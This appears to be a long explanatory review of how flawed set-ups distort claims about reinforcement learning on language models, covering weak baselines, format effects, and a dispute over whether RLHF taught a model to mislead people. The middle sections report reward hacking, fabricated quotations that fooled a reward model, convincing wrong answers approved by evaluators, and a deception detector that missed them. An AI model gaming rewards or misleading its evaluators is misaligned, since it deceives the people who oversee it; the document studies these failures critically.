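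Zhu and Kang's test with natural errors is the most relevant to ordinary practice. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them, or 62%, needed correction. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion weights, were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The test set had 498 problems, 161 of which had already been corrected. With an uncorrected test set, mistakes learned in training might have counted as correct, which would have hidden part of the difference.

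## When is a reported gain only a better fit to the evaluation format?

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluation can underestimate a model's ability before training. Much research on reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in following instructions. A base model may solve a problem without putting its answer in the expected format, or it may format the answer correctly and then start a new problem of its own. The program that extracts the answer then finds nothing or the wrong number. Reinforcement learning can correct these habits within a few dozen steps, and the developer may mistake the higher score for better reasoning.

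Verma's rule of running both models through the same script doesn't prevent this false success, because one script can suit the trained model and not the untrained one. Let V be the developer's evaluation environment, and W another with the same problems but with a prompt, temperature and extractor that suit the untrained model. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.) The reported gain then splits into two parts:

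reported gain = [S(M0, W) − S(M0, V)] + [S(M1, V) − S(M0, W)]

A better prompt can produce the first part of the gain without training. The second part can be negative, which means the prompt alone would have raised the score more than training did.

### Seven papers with doubtful baselines

In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that models had improved greatly at mathematics with hardly any supervision. Some used a single training example, some rewarded the model's own confidence, and one gave rewards at random. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers. They compared each paper's score for the model before this training with scores published elsewhere for the same model, by the developers of Qwen or in an independent re-evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower baselines.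 In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the published baseline.

Chandak and colleagues didn't rerun the models, so they could only guess at the causes, such as unsuitable temperatures, poor answer parsing, different output limits, and prompts without worked examples. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, reports that one paper scored its untrained model in a format the model couldn't follow, and that the untrained model did better than the trained one when scored in the usual boxed format. It also reports that another paper tested Qwen3 models at temperature 0, which their documentation advises against.

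Some of the comparisons were uneven because Qwen's own scores came from prompts with several worked examples, while some of the papers used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform worked examples, which take no effort to add.

The independent scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who tested many models in one standard set-up. The best-known of the criticised papers was *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), which supplied the incorrect labels that Zhu and Kang later re-examined. Both papers report scores for four of the same untrained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

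| Untrained model | Shao and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The last row suggests that a standard set-up can underestimate a base model too. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was further trained to answer requests, scored 57.5% in the same set-up. Mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two versions.

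### How much of the gain survives?

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. The first was for correct answers. The second was for answers that matched the majority vote among 64 attempts by the untrained model. For the third, they kept only the problems on which the majority was wrong and rewarded that wrong answer. The fourth was for any response with something in a box, and the fifth depended on a coin toss.

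The table adds their gains to their baseline of 49.4% and then compares the results with the baseline of 64.3% from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority answers | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
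| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The gain from rewarding boxes disappears when measured against the higher baseline. Random rewards, which had come close to correct ones, now achieve less than half as much gain. But the other four rewards still show some gain, as Graphcore Research also pointed out in a note on the paper.

A commenter on the critique objected to the last column because it compares scores from two different set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, which would leave the gain from random rewards at 21.4 points. The commenter also found the 49% baseline believable, because Qwen's own paper gave only 55.4%.

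The critics replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH collection, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had also measured about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that someone should ideally re-score all the models in one set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained models from the criticized papers had not been released. The commenter settled on a milder reading of the critique, that the criticized papers provide too little evidence for their conclusions.

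There is indirect evidence that the missing number, S(M1, W), isn't 15 points higher than S(M1, V). Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The model that Shao and colleagues trained on correct answers scored 78.5% in their own set-up. Another 15 points would take it above 93%, while Qwen's instruction-tuned version reached only 82.9% in the standard set-up. So the better set-up probably helps the untrained model far more than a well-trained one.

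If that is right, about half of the 29-point gain from correct rewards came from the unsuitable set-up, and 12 to 15 points are real improvement on this test. This is an estimate because the models and training recipes differ. There is no similar comparison for random rewards. If the standard set-up doesn't lower the trained model's score, their true gain is at least 6.5 points, but nothing here shows how much larger it might be.

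At least one trained model from the seven papers became public, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on a single example. Shao and colleagues downloaded it and measured 71.2% on MATH-500. This score is 29.6 points above their own baseline for the untrained model but only 6.6 points above the baseline reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The *Spurious Rewards* team has since released its models as well, so researchers can now measure the missing score.

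Chandak and colleagues don't need the fourth score for their main point. If the untrained model reaches 64% with a different prompt or temperature, then reaching 63% through training is not evidence of better reasoning. They would need the fourth score to show that training achieved nothing more than the change of prompt or temperature did.

### Better scores from meaningless prompts

Shao and colleagues also found strong evidence that prompts matter. When they made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The model couldn't run code, so it wrote a program and then predicted the output. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it isn't a better prompt in general.

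*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same team, reports a stranger result. A prompt made of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. Training with random rewards had brought the score only 2 points higher than that. The comparison somewhat favors the prompt, because the team chose it for its high score on the same test. The team also says that its findings about random rewards held with several other prompts, which partly answers the critique.

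Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's habit of writing code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python, and 60.9% of these were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share containing Python to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the reported gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

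Random rewards carry no information, so they shouldn't favour code or anything else. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit each update to the model.

1. Each attempt gets a random reward, so the updates push a given token's probability up as often as down. Without clipping, the pushes cancel out on average.
2. With clipping, an upward push has no effect once the token's probability is more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the attempt. Downward pushes still work there.
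3. A token that started at 2% reaches this ceiling at 2.4%. A token that started at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so nothing stops it from rising.
4. Over many updates, the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

This drift helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its most common habit is also its most accurate one. The same drift doesn't help models whose habits are less useful, and random rewards generally failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO came to prefer whichever action the model had favoured at the start.

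*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the results to test-set contamination, arguing that the Qwen2.5 models may have seen the benchmark problems before and that training then brings out remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the model involved in such recall. However, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes contamination rather than testing for it.

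Results on newer problems give some support to both explanations. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for the model to have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Either memorised answers or a coding habit that works only on familiar kinds of problem would produce this pattern.

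Shao and colleagues have also become more cautious about what the gains mean. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that reinforcement learning was bringing out useful reasoning the model had learned in pretraining. In the abstract of the revised version, from February 2026, they warn that Qwen models can show large gains from random rewards that do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

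In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of model and task to test when such surprising results hold. They studied inaccurate rewards, as well as claims that training on one example can work as well as training on a whole dataset and that a model can learn from its failed attempts alone. Many of these results appeared only when the model was already strong at the task, as measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the model little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. This fits what Rahman and colleagues found earlier, that Qwen models tolerated wrong labels better in mathematics than in graph puzzles.

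### A standard test of models from 2025

*A Sober Look* also measured how much scores depend on settings that papers often leave out. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (40 competition problems). They repeated each evaluation with 20 random seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end of that range is probably the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring runs, because no standard deviation for AIME 2024 in their main results exceeds 8.9. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, most standard deviations were below 2 points.

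Other settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score unchanged but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Lower output limits reduced accuracy by cutting off responses.

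Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, whereas base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Using a single prompt can therefore favour one side when comparing a model before and after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model. This advice seems to contradict Verma's rule that evaluations be identical, but a developer can satisfy both by keeping the problems, answer key and grader the same and choosing each model's settings on problems outside the test set.

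The main comparison used one evaluation program, with ten seeds for the small tests and three for the larger ones. The table shows some of the results. The first three rows are for a small model that had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek's R1, and the rest are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
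| Three Open-RS models | 28.9–31.3% | 21.3–24.7% | 84.1–85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting point | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Three models trained from it | 22.7–30.7% | 7.8–10.7% | 76.5–79.4% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in Open-RS, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. In their abstract, they describe the gains from reinforcement learning as modest and far below earlier claims.

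That summary understates the base models' gains. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by at least 12 points on MATH-500, far more than chance would explain. A model already trained on R1's solutions writes long, well-formed answers before reinforcement learning begins, so it has less to learn about format. It may also have less to learn about mathematics, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

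Even the 12 points may include some adjustment to format, because a standard set-up isn't necessarily the best one for a base model. On AIME 2025, the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored within 2 points of that base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to older tests, though small gains are hard to detect on a test where the base model solves fewer than 3 of 30 problems.

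These findings concern small open models from 2025 and earlier, and they don't show how reinforcement learning affects today's leading systems. Later controlled studies have been more favourable to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning worked in all their settings, and Chaudhry's models scored 7 to 11.5 points higher on the ordinary test after GRPO training.

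### A gain that depended on the decoding mode

A poor choice of decoding can make an untrained model look much weaker than it is. With greedy decoding, training raised the AIME 2024 score of Verma's 14-billion-parameter model by 16.7 points, but in thinking mode the trained model scored 23.6 points below the untrained one. Most of this reversal came from the untrained model, whose score rose by 35.8 points in thinking mode, while the trained model's fell by 4.5. The 16.7-point gain from training was therefore 19.1 points smaller, and less than half as large, as the gain Verma could have had by switching the untrained model to thinking mode.

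Both greedy scores came from the same benchmark under the same conditions, so they would have passed a check for consistent evaluation. The mistake was measuring the model in a decoding mode that nobody intended to use. Verma now states the mode with every score and compares models only when they were scored in the same mode.

In thinking mode, this model, in which training had changed all the weights, lost more than statistical uncertainty would explain. But the loss isn't a general effect of the training methods. Lighter forms of training gave scores that overlapped with the untrained model's, and a model with 32 billion weights gained 5 points.

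### Rewarding the format alone

Training a second model with a reward that ignores correctness shows more directly how much of a gain comes from format. Chaudhry did this with the number puzzles described earlier. Two control runs used the same starting model, training puzzles, recipe and random seed as one of the GRPO runs, and differed only in the reward. One rewarded any response that finished within the length limit and stated a final answer, right or wrong. The other gave rewards at random.

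| Reward | Test score | Score on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.3% | 25.0% |
| Correct answer | 78.7% | 29.5% |
| Any stated answer | 63.7% | 27.0% |
| Random | 47.7% | 22.0% |

With greedy decoding, only the reward for correct answers improved the test score, so format doesn't explain the 11.4-point gain. Each control used only one seed, and re-evaluating a model on another machine could change its test score by up to 2.3 points, so the small loss from the format reward may be noise.

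The random control doesn't test the same mechanism as *Spurious Rewards*, although it seems to contradict that paper. Chaudhry's recipe makes one update for each batch of attempts, so the model being updated is still the one that generated them, and clipping has almost nothing to act on. Shao and colleagues used the same arrangement as one way to disable clipping. By their account, random rewards without clipping should push the model in no particular direction, and a single run could end up much worse by chance. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

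The format reward looks much more effective when the model samples its answers at temperature 1. Average accuracy over eight attempts rose 17.8 points, from 42.5% to 60.3%, even though the reward never checked whether an answer was right. The share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 77% to 99%. An attempt without that line could still earn credit, because the extractor could fall back on the last number in the text. The missing lines could explain the whole gain only if the model had solved more than three quarters of the attempts that lacked them and lost credit for those solutions. Training probably also made the sampled text less erratic in other ways.

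The models that Chaudhry trained on correct answers reached between 70.1% and 77.1% on the same measure. Training with the format reward alone produced between half and two thirds of that improvement, but none of the improvement under greedy decoding.

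## Has a flawed set-up been read as evidence of deception or lost safety?

Faults in training and evaluation can also distort claims about how a model behaves, such as whether it misleads people or refuses dangerous requests. One well-documented dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a sample of answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the model being trained is rewarded for answers the reward model scores highly.

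### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model better at persuading people that it is right without making it right more often. Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues said they used only standard methods, so any misleading behaviour would be unintended. The paper's importance depends largely on that claim, which critics later disputed.

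One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, APPS, the model had to write programs. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests.

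People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
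|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it measures how convincing the mistakes were. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

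Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that rewarded answers for being truly correct. Answers were correct more often, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training with the flawed rewards. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem, since the same training software worked when the reward was accurate.

"Misleading" here describes the effect on the evaluators, and the results don't establish that the model knew its answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their programming model. They conclude that detectors tested on models deliberately trained to deceive may miss misleading behaviour that arises by itself. The programming model may also have had no internal sign of the error for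 a detector to find.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the original paper's result. Their post appeared on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They had planned to build on the paper, and when they re-ran its reading experiment with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly.

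They also noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model released by Wen and colleagues already chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the right answers are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always picks one letter scores about 50% whatever the story says.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to code that cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. This is one model's estimate by a strict standard, since GPT-4o was told to check whether the right answer followed unambiguously.

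Suppose the shortened story settles 13% of questions, the model gets all of those right, and it guesses between two answers on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 50% = 56.5%

The original model scored about 52% before RLHF, so even excellent training could have added only four or five points, unless the wording of the options revealed the answer.

The reward model had even worse information. It received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story. But the evaluation compared each choice with the true answer, and the human evaluators had the whole passage.

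### How the reward can rise while accuracy stays flat

The following example is invented.

1. A story reveals near its end that a sailor hid a letter in a clock. The model in training receives only the opening, which describes a harbour.
2. The question asks where the letter is. Option A is the clock and option B is the boat. The model makes four attempts, two for each option. For each option, one attempt contains a made-up quotation and the other gives a vague reason.
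3. The reward model can't check the quotations, but they sound convincing. It gives 0.8 to both attempts that contain one and 0.4 to the other two.
4. The average is 0.6, so the update makes quotations more likely. It pushes equally towards A and B, so the choice of answer doesn't improve.
5. Over thousands of questions, the average reward climbs from 0.6 towards 0.8, while accuracy stays near 50%.

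If a second story put the letter in the boat but kept the same question, options and attempts, the reward model would have to give the same four scores, even though the right answer had switched. It can reward correct answers only to the extent that the question or the argument happens to hint at them. It also doesn't correct a habit of always choosing B, because B with a good argument scores as high as A with one.

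The evaluation correctly showed that the model had not become more accurate, but it is unclear why the model invented evidence. In this set-up, it may have learned to do so because it could rarely find the right answer and earned little or no extra reward when it did.

### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then ran the reading experiment with the full story available to both the model in training and the reward model. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy increasing from 49% to 72%.

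The repairs also required replacing Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000. The model now had to reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. A new prompt told the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word, which directly discourages made-up evidence.

To see how much the missing story mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the story again and hid it from the reward model.

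| Set-up | True accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% before, 50% after | Yes |
| New model and prompts, story shortened or hidden | Little better than guessing | No |
| New model and prompts, full story | 49% before, 72% after | No |

The middle row conflicts with one of their main claims. They write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the shortened stories and the reward model's lack of information, but it didn't return when they restored both faults. Something about the new model or prompts must have stopped it, and they didn't test which. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or with slightly more realistic prompts. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the faults caused the reward hacking. The last two rows support a narrower conclusion, that the model needed the full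 story to become more accurate.

Their definition of reward hacking, which requires the reward to rise and true accuracy to fall, also makes the comparison less informative. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points, which could easily happen by chance on a test of 250 questions. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays flat wouldn't count as reward hacking, although this is essentially what Wen and colleagues reported.

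Part of the improvement to 72% may come from the model learning the answer format. The post's appendix gives different figures for the repaired run, from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options should give about 50%, so 36% suggests that many responses contained no readable answer. The post reports a temporary dip in accuracy early in training, when more responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. The final score is well above guessing, so the trained model was evidently using the stories. It is less clear how much of that ability came from RLHF, because Llama 3.1 may already have been able to answer many of the questions when it finished its response.

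Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. But the most striking result in the original paper was that people approved more of the wrong answers. The repaired model still got about 28% of questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. Training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

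Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings. The reading experiment with the task-specific reward model had the same missing information, so their criticism probably applies there too. In the programming experiment, by contrast, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that these limits may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check, but they didn't train a programming model to test this. They would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

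The programming result is therefore still the stronger evidence that RLHF can produce convincing mistakes, though it may have a fairly simple explanation. The reward depended on two easy tests, and the evaluators also relied on easy tests, so a program that handled only simple cases could pass both sets. In one of the paper's examples, a program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

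### A design choice or a defect?

The original authors replied that the limited information was part of the design. People with little time can't check every claim against a long text, so a reward model without the story stands in for a hurried judge. Judges in earlier research on debates between models also lacked the full story. The authors also said that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

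The comparison with a hurried judge is partly fair, since an ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes for 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had three. But a hurried reader can still look up a quotation, while the reward model had no text to check it against. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues also took the verdicts for their task-specific reward model from people who had worked without a time limit. Nor does a judge's lack of time justify shortening the story for the model that has to answer the question.

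Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention these features of the set-up. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists what each model received and leaves the story out of the reward model's entry. But the table also leaves it out of the entry for the model in training, which did receive a shortened version. A reader could easily have assumed that the table was abbreviated, especially since the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

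The reading experiments are best understood as showing what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its grader has enough information to find the right answer. They are poor evidence about how often a well-built system would learn to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

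### A loss of safety measured with ten prompts

An evaluation can also suggest a loss of safety because it is too small. Xu and colleagues, whose work on truncated answers appeared earlier, tested whether training a model on its own answers made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate of the model trained with STaR fell by 10 points, but the test had only ten prompts, so this was a difference of one prompt. The drop would have been easy to believe because it agreed with earlier reports that such training erodes safety.

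They then wrote 50 prompts on subjects such as fraud, violence and self-harm, and sampled four responses to each. They ran this larger test three times on the same saved models, so any difference between runs came from measurement, not training. The table shows the change in refusal rate after training, in percentage points.

| Run | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −11.5 |
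| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

None of the three runs confirmed the 10-point loss for STaR. The second run showed a statistically significant loss of 11.5 points for the majority-vote model, and someone who ran the test only once could have published that as a safety finding. The other two runs on the same model showed almost no change.

Even 50 prompts were too few to settle the question. Four responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so 200 responses collected this way carry less information than responses to 200 different prompts. Xu and colleagues calculate that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 9 to 12 points or more. They therefore claim only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, and decline to say that the training was safe. All six changes in the table are negative, so a small real loss remains possible.

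Xu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters, which could also mislead. If training taught a model to deflect a harmful request politely without such a phrase, the test would record a loss of safety even though the model still hadn't helped. They acknowledge this weakness but did not check how often it occurred.

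## How can a mismatch be told apart from a real training failure?

When something is wrong, the training reward usually rises while the evaluation score stays flat or falls. This pattern can come from a mismatch between the environments or from a model that has learned the wrong thing. A developer who confuses the two may keep a bad model or discard a good one.

| Explanation | What happened | What the developer should find |
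|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The model improved, but the evaluation environment hides it | The gain appears when both models attempt the evaluation's problems in the training environment |
| Reward hacking | The model earns reward without doing the task | A trusted grader rejects many attempts that earned a reward |
| Narrow learning | The model improved only on problems like those in training | The gain depends on the problems, whatever the environment |
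| Forgetting | Training damaged an older ability | The trained model fails problems that the untrained one solved, in both environments |
| Chance | The scores moved by luck | The change shrinks or reverses with more problems or repeat runs |
| Optimiser bug | The software computed or applied the updates wrongly | The same recipe gives a better model in another program |
| Trainer-sampler mismatch | The updates used the wrong token probabilities | Two programs disagree more and more about the same tokens |

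Several of these causes can affect the same run. An optimiser bug or a trainer-sampler mismatch usually limits the training reward as well as the evaluation score, so a steadily rising training reward is some evidence against either cause.

When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, Verma suspects reward hacking first. His troubleshooting guide starts by checking the parts of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. In one of his runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One of his rankings, based on 36 test samples, changed when he used 500, so it makes sense to rule out chance before looking for a deeper cause.

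### Starting with the cheapest checks

In an invented example, an agent answers questions about company accounts by searching documents and running small programs. Its training reward has risen steadily, but its evaluation score on 100 new questions has gone from 35% before training to 34% after. The developer still has both models and all their transcripts.

The easiest check is to read failed transcripts, starting with questions the untrained model got right. In some, a tool result is cut off before the figure the agent needs. In others, the agent finds the right figure and boxes it, but the evaluation extractor reads only lines that begin with "Answer:". The training extractor accepts a boxed answer or, if there is none, the last number in the text. The developer should also read some rewarded training attempts, where reward hacking would show.

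Next, the developer re-grades the stored evaluation outputs with the training extractor and grader. This takes minutes, since no model has to generate anything. The trained model's score rises from 34% to 41% and the untrained model's falls from 35% to 34%, so the measured effect of training changes from a 1-point loss to a 7-point gain.

Re-grading shows where two graders disagree but not which one is right, so someone has to read the disputed answers. Here the answers are correct, and the evaluation wrongly rejected them. If they had been wrong answers that the training grader accepted, the same numbers would have been evidence of reward hacking. Re-grading also can't undo the effects of a different prompt, tool or limit, because these have already affected the stored text.

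A crossed evaluation takes more compute because both models have to attempt the 100 questions again, this time in the training environment. The untrained model scores 30% and the trained one 60%. Training therefore raised the score by 30 points in the training environment and lowered it by 1 in the evaluation environment, a distortion of 31 points. The questions are new to both models, so memorised answers can't explain the 60%. Re-grading accounted for 8 of the 31 points, and the other 23 must come from something that changed what the agent did.

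### What narrow learning would look like

Suppose instead that the training questions all used accounts in one standard layout and the evaluation questions use other layouts. To tell narrow learning from a mismatch, the developer needs another set of new questions that resemble those in training. The table gives made-up figures for the gains each explanation would produce.

| Questions | Environment | Gain with a mismatch | Gain with narrow learning |
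|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Training | +30 | +30 |
| Similar to training | Evaluation | −1 | +29 |
| Evaluation set | Training | +30 | 0 |
| Evaluation set | Evaluation | −1 | −1 |

A mismatch makes the model's gain depend on the environment it is tested in. If the model learned too narrowly, the gain depends on the questions instead, and fixing the evaluation environment will not reveal it. Forgetting would appear as a clear loss on the evaluation set in both the training and evaluation environments. If the model improved on the training questions but not on new ones like them, it probably memorised the training questions.

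### Swapping one component at a time

The crossed evaluation shows that the environment matters, but not which part of it. To find out, the developer starts with the evaluation environment and switches one component at a time back to its training version. In the invented case, the environments differ only in the answer format the extractor accepts and the length limit on tool results.

| Evaluation environment | Untrained model | Trained model | Gain |
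|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35% | 34% | −1 |
| With the training limit on tool results | 31% | 52% | +21 |
| With the training answer format | 34% | 41% | +7 |
| With both | 30% | 60% | +30 |

The extractor runs on finished text, so the developer can grade both the old attempts and any new ones both ways. Filling in the whole table therefore takes only one new set of attempts per model, generated with the longer limit.

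For the trained model, restoring the limit adds 18 points and restoring the format adds 7, for a sum of 25, but restoring both adds 26. The extra point could be a question on which the agent needs both repairs, because the short limit hides the figure and the agent boxes the figure once it can see it. The sum can also be too large, because it counts an attempt twice if either repair alone would rescue it. The number of points the limit is responsible for therefore depends on the order of the repairs. Restoring the limit adds 18 points if the developer does it first and 19 if the format has already been restored.

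One point out of 100 questions could easily be luck, but interactions can be much larger. If every lost attempt needed both repairs, each single swap would show no improvement, and the developer might wrongly rule out both components. It also helps to start with the training environment and introduce one evaluation component at a time. For environments that differ in six components, working in both directions takes 12 partial swaps, whereas testing every combination means testing 64.

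The untrained model must also be rescored after each swap. In the table, longer tool results lower its score from 35% to 30%, perhaps because they fill up its context. A developer who compared the trained model's 60% with the old 35% would report a gain of 25 points instead of 30. The error can be much more serious. If the longer limit had also raised the untrained model's score from 35% to 53%, the trained model's rise from 34% to 52% would not be evidence that training helped, because the trained model would still score one point below the untrained one.

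### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

None of these swaps will fix a model whose weights have deteriorated. Trainer-sampler mismatch, which researchers usually call training-inference mismatch, can cause this damage.

Large training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both programs load the same weights but give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they differ in numerical precision and in the order of their calculations. The order matters because computers round intermediate results. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

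The algorithm assumes that the attempts came from the model it is updating, and strictly speaking they came from a slightly different one. A common correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's share of the update by

trainer's probability / sampler's probability

If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trainer gives it 0.1, the token turns up twice as often as it would under the trainer's probabilities, so the correction halves its weight. Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower at each of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer would be 37% of the sampler's. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel.

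Besides rounding, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mismatch to samplers that still run an older version of the weights and to sampling settings, such as top-p, that change the distribution the tokens come from.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems and compared, at each step, the probabilities that the two programs gave to whole answers. The disagreement rose sharply around step 300, as validation accuracy collapsed. Several versions of importance sampling prolonged the run, but only one prevented the collapse.

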